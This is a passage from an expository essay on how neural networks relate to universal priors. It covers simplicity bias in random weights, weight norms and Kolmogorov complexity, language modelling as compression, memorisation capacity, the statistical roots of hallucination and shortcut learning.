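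To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used networks built from tanh, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. When they drew the weights from a wider bell curve, the networks entered a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, complex functions as a group were far more likely than simple ones, though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. In networks built from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the spread of the weights made almost no difference.

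The researchers then trained the networks on half of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors on that half, and tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and choosing one at random does no better than chance on the rest. On simple target functions, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

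In another test, they rejected any function above a set complexity limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the networks usually could not fit the training data. Raising it beyond the target's complexity steadily increased a random learner's errors but hardly affected the strongly biased network, which rarely produced complex functions anyway.

This could still have been an effect of training rather than of the bias in random weights. To check, the researchers used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, for example, has about a one in 850 chance of agreeing with 64 examples. The researchers multiplied these chances by the probabilities measured from random weights, and the results predicted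 the complexity of the trained networks' functions well. For this small problem, the bias present before training explains most of the difference between the two networks.

The evidence from images is less direct, because these problems are too large for the full Bayesian calculation, and it rests on a similar pattern of results. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also made more errors when their initial weights were drawn from a wider distribution or when they had more layers. Replacing some of the correct labels with wrong ones made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of the strongly biased networks.

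They also could not make the bias much stronger than an ordinary network's. A stronger bias might not be an improvement, since it would make complex functions harder to learn when the data require them.

### Small weights and short programs

Random sampling shows which functions are common, but training also changes the weights. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it helps fit the data. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one kind of network, keeping the weights as small as possible amounts to keeping a program short.

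The theorem covers looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers again and again. Its working memory grows with each step, so it can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step size, up to a fixed maximum. If each non-zero weight is a single step above or below zero, the total size of the weights, measured in these steps, is simply the number of non-zero weights. Let N be the smallest total among all such networks that output a string x. The theorem says that

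N ≈ K(x) / log₂ K(x),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(x) grows. The same holds for networks that compute a function. The proof has two parts:

- A program can describe a network by listing the positions of its non-zero weights. With N of them, each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the whole program takes about N log₂ N bits. N therefore can't be much smaller than K(x)/log₂ K(x).
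- A network can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a large table. A small circuit reads the table, and the loop then runs the program. This needs only about K(x)/log₂ K(x) non-zero weights.

The approximation can be poor at practical sizes. If the shortest program for a book has 1.6 million bits, the formula gives about 78,000 non-zero weights. The table in Musat's proof would need about 508,000, because terms that vanish in the limit are still large at this length. A table that needs fewer weights may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

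Musat also connects the theorem to training. Suppose we choose the network that minimises the code length of the training data plus a penalty on the size of the weights. If the penalty has the right strength, this network compresses the data about as well as the best two-part description, again in the limit of very complex data. For a total of 1.6 million bits, the right penalty is about 21 bits per non-zero weight. A rough estimate of the total is enough, because an error of a factor of two changes the penalty by only one bit per weight.

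Finding the smallest network for a string is much harder. If an algorithm could always do it, we could count the network's weights to compute arbitrarily large lower bounds on K, which no algorithm can do. The theorem therefore describes the best possible result of weight decay, and Musat acknowledges that it does not establish whether training gets close to that result.

The theorem also does not show that random weights follow a universal prior. Musat considers increasingly large looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. If the average number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with few non-zero weights become vanishingly rare. If the average stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything. He leaves open whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs. Mingard and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks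 of a fixed size that always give an answer.

### Counting whole regions of weights

In many networks, different settings of the weights compute the same function. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) relates this redundancy to code length under a universal prior. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter values give the same predictions.

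Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ab, where a and b can each be anything from −1/2 to 1/2. If the coin is fair, any pair in which a or b is zero describes it perfectly. Learning two separate parameters from a million flips usually takes about 20 bits, 10 for each. Learning a and b for the fair coin takes no more than about 10 bits in total, apart from a constant, because so many pairs are nearly right and we don't have to specify which one.

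The theory expresses this saving as a learning coefficient, λ. In an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, but redundancy can make it much smaller. For the coin, λ is 1/2 instead of 1. Troiani and Murfet prove that for n independent samples,

code length under M ≤ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a constant,

with every term in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits. L is the average code length per sample under the best parameter values, and m is a whole number that is usually 1 but is 2 for the coin. The constant includes the length of a program that describes the model.

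The proof uses one program that samples from the model forever. The program starts with the whole range of parameter values and gradually narrows it, so the t-th sample's probability is wrong by a factor of at most about e^(1/t²). These errors add up to less than 2.4 bits, however many samples there are. The prior's regret against this program is at most a fixed number of bits, which gives the bound for M.

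The result requires several assumptions:

- The parameters lie in a bounded region, and small changes in them cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- Every possible sample has at least some fixed positive probability.
- A program can compute the model's probabilities and the prior weight of each small region of parameters.
- For the formula with λ, the samples are independent draws from one distribution, and the model meets some further mathematical conditions.

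Successive letters of a book are not independent, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. We could treat whole documents as the samples, but then they would all have to be the same length.

The bound shows only that the universal prior does at least nearly as well as Bayesian learning with a given model. It doesn't show that a network trained in the usual way resembles either of them. If the model fits English poorly, nL is large and the bound is weak.

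### Training on the output of random programs

Researchers can also try to train a universal prior into a network, rather than rely on the bias of random weights. The toy machine in the first section shows why this might work. Suppose a network sees a long series of the machine's outputs, each from a new random program, and is trained to minimise their average code length. The best it can do is match the machine's own probabilities, such as 35/38 for another 1 after 1111. Memorising old outputs doesn't help much, because the next one comes from a new program, so the network has to learn to infer from the first few symbols what is likely to follow.

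Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a universal machine in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Because an uncomputable prior cannot be sampled exactly, training requires a limit on running time. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, reports that transformers outperformed every other type of network on these data. The transformers did worse on sequences whose lengths differed from those in training, which Young attributes to how they represented positions.

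*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) replaces the universal machine with random neural networks. Bloem generated random characters and passed them through networks with random weights, in one example through three networks in a row. This processing can't add information, but it adds patterns, such as some characters recurring more often than others. Bloem compares the process to a monkey at a computer, which would produce Shakespeare sooner than a monkey at a typewriter because it only has to hit on a program that prints the plays.

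He also proves that repeatedly passing data through random models can bring its distribution closer to a universal prior. A mixture of random models predicts almost as well as any model in it, and another pass can produce data that no single model would. With suitably chosen recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, the mixture approaches a universal prior as the number of passes and the length of the strings grow.

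Bloem trained a transformer on such data and tested it on six simple datasets it had not trained on. It predicted all six better than chance, which is 8 bits per character, and larger networks did better. On some datasets it also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from counts of what followed the previous few characters, up to five. On others the Markov model did better, even where Bloem had designed the data so that a better method exists. This Markov model is a low standard for text because it misses any pattern longer than six characters.

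The method also worked on natural language and computer code. Networks trained first on random computations and then on real data learned the real data faster, and generalised better, than networks trained only on real data. Bloem suggests that general structure transfers rather than knowledge of the world. For example, a character that is common at the start of a sequence is usually common later too, both in novels and in the output of random networks. But the network has to learn from English that *u* follows *q*, because random computation gives no reason to expect it.

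### Learning from many documents

Young argues that Solomonoff induction describes language model training poorly, because it predicts a single sequence, whereas language models learn from a collection of documents. We could join the documents into one sequence, but their order would then become part of the data. If someone had sorted them alphabetically, the predictor would also learn the sorting.

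His alternative starts with a mixture of universal priors, each with its own reference machine. Each document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability that the machine's prior gives to that document. If one prior encodes a typical English document in 1,000 fewer bits than another, one such document multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 2^1,000. The order of the documents doesn't matter. Like an ordinary universal prior, the mixture has bounded regret, which is at most k bits against the prior of any machine that starts with a weight of 2^−k.

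Young proves that the mixture is a universal prior both before and after learning from a collection of documents. Learning from documents is therefore equivalent to changing the reference machine. A prior that has learned from a library of English assigns short programs to English texts, much as a machine with *Hamlet* built in has a short program for *Hamlet*. The mixture is no easier to compute than an ordinary universal prior, so it is an ideal rather than a practical method.

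Young also cites evidence from real language models. One study found that models learned better when training kept them from using one document to predict the next than when it simply joined documents. Another found that models improved more from further training on examples they had predicted badly than on those they had predicted well. Both results fit his account, but they also fit other theories, since an unrelated document could distract any learner and most learners gain more from their mistakes.

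### Whether "approximation" means anything

Mingard and colleagues point out that Solomonoff induction also gives simpler hypotheses more weight while excluding none that fit the data. They say much more work is needed to find out whether the connection is "superficial or profound". Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat the bias they measured as a stand-in for the universal prior.

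His main argument is the objection described earlier, that any computable predictor counts as an approximation on a suitable machine. The machine only has to run a copy of the predictor first and run other programs after the time limit. This works for a good language model, but also for a program that always predicts that a pattern will break, so we learn nothing about a network from the fact that it approximates a universal prior on some machine.

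A similar argument applies to the word "simplicity". Since any set of probabilities corresponds to a code, a learner that preferred functions with no repeated patterns would still favour simplicity in a code that gave those functions short names. On this view, Mingard and colleagues have found that their networks favour functions that a Lempel–Ziv compressor can shorten. Sterkenburg accepts that this is interesting and possibly significant, but thinks it is only a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit this bias. Putnam's argument implies that a network also lacks the universal prior's guarantee of eventually learning every computable pattern.

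One reply is that the networks' preference doesn't depend on a code invented to fit them. Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results, and the Lempel–Ziv method long predates these experiments. This makes the finding more informative than the claim that some code fits, but it shows only that the bias matches a family of familiar measures.

A stronger reply is to fix the machine and the time limit before training the network. The machine in Sterkenburg's argument has the predictor built in, so by the same reasoning as for *Hamlet*, its interpreter on an ordinary computer must be about as long as the shortest program for the predictor. Once we rule out such machines, the claim that a network predicts nearly as well as the time-limited prior can be false, and experiments on the output of random programs can test it. Sterkenburg anticipates part of this reply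 and says that an argument for one machine over others looks suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias. He is right, but the comparison still has a definite answer once the machine is chosen.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the same point about simplicity, so they base their prior on an information vantage point. They argue there is preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this prior.

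A useful bias could exist before any learning. For example, each creature in a population might compute a fixed function and survive only if it gives the right answer each day. The creatures alive after three days have passed three tests, but if every function was equally common at the start, they do no better than chance on the fourth. If small circuits form more easily than large ones, functions that small circuits can compute are more common from the beginning, and the survivors do better whenever the right answers come from such a function. A neural network's random initial weights play the same part as the initial population, and there too the bias helps only if the right answers come from functions it favors.

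### What this implies for learning text

The Boolean experiment can't show whether networks favour short programs in general, because each function is only 128 bits long and the choice of programming language can easily change a program's length by more than that. The digits of π and the output of a pseudorandom generator have short programs, but Lempel–Ziv compression barely shortens them. The networks that made no progress on rule 30 suggest that networks don't always learn patterns generated by short rules. In this respect, networks are more like the reader with limited computation than like a universal prior.

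A bias towards simple Boolean functions also doesn't imply that a network will learn English well. To predict English, a network has to compute a function that turns the preceding text into probabilities for what comes next. Suppose the network's bias gives a function that does this well a probability of about 2^−C. As with the regret bounds, the function has to save about C bits on the training text before it outweighs much simpler alternatives. If C is 300,000, a single book could almost be enough, but if C is 3 billion, the network needs a large library. We can't work out C from experiments on functions of seven bits.

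Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks don't simply fit noise from why one such network predicts better than another, and their experiments address the first question. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases well beyond simplicity. Two networks with the same preference among Boolean functions could therefore need very different amounts of training text.

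Training on random computations is more relevant to text, because it teaches a network to find patterns in long sequences. But random programs give no letter a special role, so a network trained only on their output should predict a novel about equally well whether or not it is written in a simple substitution cipher. Anyone who reads English would find the original far easier to predict.

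## What language models take from text

A network trained on English predicts a novel more accurately than the same novel in cipher, because training reduces the code length of English text.

### Training as compression

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. The loss on each token, measured in bits, is that token's code length, so the losses on a text add up to the text's code length under the model.

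Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on. If the first three tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and about six bits can specify a number inside it. A decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text. Even for a whole book, the file is at most about two bits longer than the sum of the losses.

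The loss leaves out the size of the weights, which a universal prior would count. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They compressed a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, recorded speech and random data. Their language models included Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned mainly from text, and a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia alone. The language models had to compress the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

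| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Random data | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, used by 7zip | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| PNG, made for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 | 89.5 |
| Small transformer | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 | 14,008.3 |

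Chinchilla compressed images and speech better than the programs designed for them. (The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.) Its result on text is less surprising, since its training data included Wikipedia. But that data probably contained few images or sound recordings in any form, so Chinchilla must have learned their patterns from the first part of each piece.

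A universal prior also adapts to whatever data it receives, and the large model, Chinchilla, is much more like it in this respect than the small one is. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images because it kept giving high probabilities to continuations that suited Wikipedia. A universal prior on an ordinary reference machine can't expand the images this much, because its copying program never adds more than about a hundred bits to the length of the data. Chinchilla added 0.8 per cent to the random data, or about 8 million bytes.

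Delétang and colleagues added Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, to the size of its compressed text, and the total was 140 times the size of the original text. At the same compression rate, Chinchilla would need to compress about 950 billion bytes of text to match LZMA2. For each amount of text, they found a best model size, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved. Tommy He's network avoided most of this added size by learning as it compressed.

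The penalty is also much smaller when spread over the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters (about 32 billion bytes) trained on 15 trillion tokens. Storing the parameters in full would add less than 0.02 bits per token.

*Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) qualifies the result for other kinds of data. It points out that the original experiment used greyscale images, and that treating each colour channel as a separate greyscale image has many limitations.

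### Grammar first, then common facts, then rare ones

A low loss doesn't show whether a model has learned general rules or particular facts. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this distinction with Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives the shortest data part for each length of model. They argue that a short model should contain the patterns that recur in almost every sentence, such as syntax. A longer model should also contain common facts, and a still longer one rare facts. Anything that doesn't fit in the model stays in the data part.

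They turn this into a mathematical model of text in which each sentence expresses one fact by means of a fixed set of syntactic rules. The supply of facts is unlimited. If n − 1 sentences have covered K different facts, the next sentence introduces a new fact with probability

(b + dK)/(n − 1 + b),

where b and d are constants and d is between 0 and 1. A fact that has already come up m times returns with probability (m − d)/(n − 1 + b). Suppose d is 0.7, b is 1, and 1,000 sentences have covered 100 facts. The next sentence then introduces a new fact about 7 per cent of the time, and a fact mentioned 50 times comes up again about 5 per cent of the time. As in Dębowski's model, a few facts are very common and most are rare.

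For N sentences, an ideal learner's average extra code length per sentence, compared with someone who knew all the rules and facts, is at most roughly

A/N^(1−d) + B/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. A and B depend on how many constants describe each fact and the syntax. The B term shrinks quickly because the number of syntactic rules is fixed, so the bits needed to learn them are spread over more and more sentences. The A term shrinks slowly because the number of different facts grows roughly as N^d. From training runs on a large collection of educational web pages, Pan and colleagues infer that 1/d is between 1.35 and 1.5 for real text. On these figures, ten times as much text reduces the syntax term to a tenth but only about halves the facts term.

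A similar calculation applies to the size of the model. If a model can store C bits and each fact takes about the same number of bits, it does best by storing the most common facts until the space runs out. The remaining facts add an average code length proportional to C^(1−1/d). Doubling the capacity would reduce this added length by 22 to 29 per cent.

To test these predictions, Pan and colleagues trained networks on descriptions of invented individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. At the start of training, the loss fell for common and rare individuals alike, which the researchers interpret as the network learning syntax. It then fell for the most common individuals first and the rarer ones later. Larger networks learned rarer facts. A network with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, however many times it went through the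 data. When all the individuals were equally common, the loss hardly improved with network size up to a critical size, then dropped sharply.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained networks on real web pages and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts. Small networks failed on questions about rare facts, but larger ones could answer some of them. This evidence is less exact because the researchers estimated how often each fact occurred in the training text from the popularity of its answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data, and that they treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

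Other research suggests that models learn easier general patterns first. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), deep transformers typically learn patterns that involve a few parts of the input before patterns that involve many.

A universal prior would learn in much the same order, since a rule that helps with every sentence offsets the length of its description sooner than a rule that helps with one sentence in a million. But once it has learned that birthdays don't change, it can predict a birthday confidently after a single mention. The threshold of 508 mentions comes from the limited size of the network, and perhaps from how it was trained.

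### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues measured this limit directly. They first had to separate memorising a text from predicting it. A model might complete "2 to the power of 100 equals" correctly because it had seen the answer or because it could do arithmetic. They therefore compared the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The amount memorised is the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the encoding of an example, beyond what the reference model already saves.

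Random data contains nothing general to learn, so everything a network stores about it is memorised. Researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. They trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on collections of different sizes. The number of bits memorised rose with the size of the collection, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences.

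Most of these experiments used 16 bits for each parameter. Using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models didn't use most of the extra precision to store data. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might let models store more.

Other experiments give different numbers:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts.
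- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model, and measured 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. Its true capacity may be higher.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is therefore specific to one kind of network, data and training. Still, at that rate, a large model could memorise very little of its training text. The model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens.

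Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicate passages. On small collections, the networks memorised individual passages. Once the collection contained more bits than a network could store, memorisation fell and the network's predictions on new text improved. One explanation is that a network without enough room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. Networks trained on large collections reproduced the endings of training passages no more often than the endings of passages they had never seen, so the researchers attribute the correct endings to general knowledge.

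This resembles a universal prior's preference for shared rules, but the reason is different. The prior favors a rule as soon as it saves more bits than it takes to describe, even if there is plenty of room to store every example. Ordinary training doesn't count the bits stored in the weights, so a network with spare capacity is under less pressure to find the rule. Weight decay adds some pressure, though nobody has shown that it works as well as Musat's theorem allows.

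### Unseen facts and confident errors

Researchers say that a language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Their argument builds on a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

They relate generating true statements to the task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements. The classifier receives equal numbers of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and errors, drawn at random from E. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The proof compares the two kinds of mistake this classifier can make:

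- The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors that the classifier accepts is therefore no larger than the total probability of those errors under the model.
- If the classifier rejects many valid statements, a well-calibrated model must give a similar total probability to statements below the threshold. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, so the rest goes to errors.

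Adding the two gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability they have in the training distribution. A model with a small δ is well calibrated in this limited sense. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

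Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A birthday that never appears in the training text can't be worked out from the others, so no classifier can tell the right date from the wrong ones. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how much probability belongs to such unseen facts. If 20 per cent of the training examples state a birthday that appears only once, about 20 per cent of further examples would concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared yet. A calibrated model gives roughly this much probability to statements about those birthdays, and has to guess the dates.

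Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples that state a fact seen only once, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples, perfect calibration and s at 20 per cent, the error rate is at least 18 per cent. With only a million examples the guarantee falls to about 8 per cent.

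The theorem allows the model to remember correctly every fact it has seen once. The number of such facts matters because it indicates how many other facts the text has left out. Each one is noise at its first mention, in the same sense as the prisoner's number, and if a text is still introducing new ones at a high rate, more text would probably introduce many more.

The theorem assumes that the facts are independent and random, that each can be stated in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect violations of the last two assumptions to make errors more common. The assumption of randomness matters more. Other details in the text might partly predict a birthday; for example, a child born on a saint's day might be given that saint's name. A model that learned this pattern would make fewer errors than the theorem requires.

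*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their false statements, as expected from the trade-off in the theorem.

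Some false statements have other causes. According to the 2023 paper, the titles of published articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. The network that failed on facts it had seen hundreds of times lacked capacity. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it received the word as a few multi-letter tokens. A similar model that spelled out the word before answering counted correctly. A universal prior would avoid the errors with references and letters, but it would predict a birthday that appears nowhere in its data no better than the networks do.

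For an unknown birthday, the ideal predictor would give each date a probability of about 1/365. These probabilities express its uncertainty accurately, and encoding the actual date would take about 8.5 bits. A continuation sampled from the predictor would usually contain a specific date, because biographies usually do, and that date would be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The words "I don't know" would appear only as often as they do in similar passages. The prediction is as good as the evidence allows, and the error arises when someone treats a sample from it as a statement of fact.

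A system can avoid these errors if it doesn't have to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. They therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Companies train base models further before releasing them, and this training can make the models abstain more or less often.

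Kalai and colleagues blame tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of success is better than no answer. They propose telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which it should answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports that on a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model that abstained much more often, but o4-mini was wrong 75 per cent of the time.

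This account of the tests is plausible, but the theorem doesn't support it because the theorem is about base models. A system that used a universal prior to choose answers under the same scoring rule would also guess.

### When an easy cue is enough

Networks can also miss clear structure in their data if something simpler predicts the answer. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to distinguish the classes. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that every network Shah's team trained relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change the networks' answers, and neither using larger networks nor applying several standard methods for making them more robust changed this reliance.

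The 2026 work itself finds signs of attention to the vehicle in the components that its analysis ranks as most important. Both findings could be right if a network encodes something about the vehicle but hardly uses it in its answers.

A universal prior would behave like Shah's networks. Suppose a rule for telling cars from trucks takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for telling 0 from 1. The prior then favours the digit rule by 2^10,000 to one. Both rules fit every example perfectly, so more examples of the same kind never change these odds.

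When the complex cue predicts better, the prior switches to it once the bits saved make up for the longer description, just as it moves from a modest model of English to a richer one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch at the same point. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and each image offered three cues:

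- The shape of the digit determined the answer, apart from some added noise.
- The colour of the digit was often associated with the answer and was very easy to learn.
- A pattern of dots along the edge identified the group the image came from. Combined with the other cues, it could give the best predictions of all, but a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use it.

Prequential coding gave an estimate of each rule's description length, based on how quickly a network learned the rule when the other cues were shuffled. In one set of experiments, networks relied on colour with few examples and on shape with more. In another, they switched from shape to the dots. Making colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more dot patterns delayed the second. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the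 networks changed gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This is good evidence that networks trade complexity against accuracy much as a two-part code does. It is weaker evidence that the rules that are complex for a network are also complex under the prior, because the researchers measured complexity by how hard each rule was for the same kind of network to learn. A rule with a very short program can still be hard for a network to learn, as rule 30 was.

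The experiment also shows that more data can make a network less reliable. The dots improved predictions within the training groups but were useless or misleading for images from new groups. A network trained on a moderate number of examples relied on shape, so it did better on new groups than a network trained on many examples. A universal prior would make the same shift from shape to dots, because it also learns whatever predicts its data.

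Some shortcuts seem to come from training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classifying textures often relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine ones predicted better. It explains this with an earlier analysis of a one-layer network, in which the training signal for a simple feature kept the same direction while the signal for a complex feature fluctuated. With enough data, predictions from a universal prior would come to rely on the fine patterns, regardless of the path of training.

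Making a network larger is often not enough to remove its preference for easy cues. More varied data can help by making those cues fail more often. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on other data also helps, because a network that already represents shapes needs fewer extra bits to use them.

These experiments used images with one label each, whereas a language model has to predict every word, so a complex idea that doesn't help predict one word may help predict another. Even so, some kinds of understanding save very few bits. Suppose a detective novel has five equally likely suspects. Working out the murderer from the clues saves log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, when the detective first gives the name. If a crude cue, such as how often each suspect appears, already saves one bit, solving the mystery saves only 1.3 more. If the ability to solve mysteries took 100,000 bits to describe,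 it would take about 76,000 such novels to save that many bits, unless the same reasoning also helped predict court reports, scientific arguments and the rest of the text.
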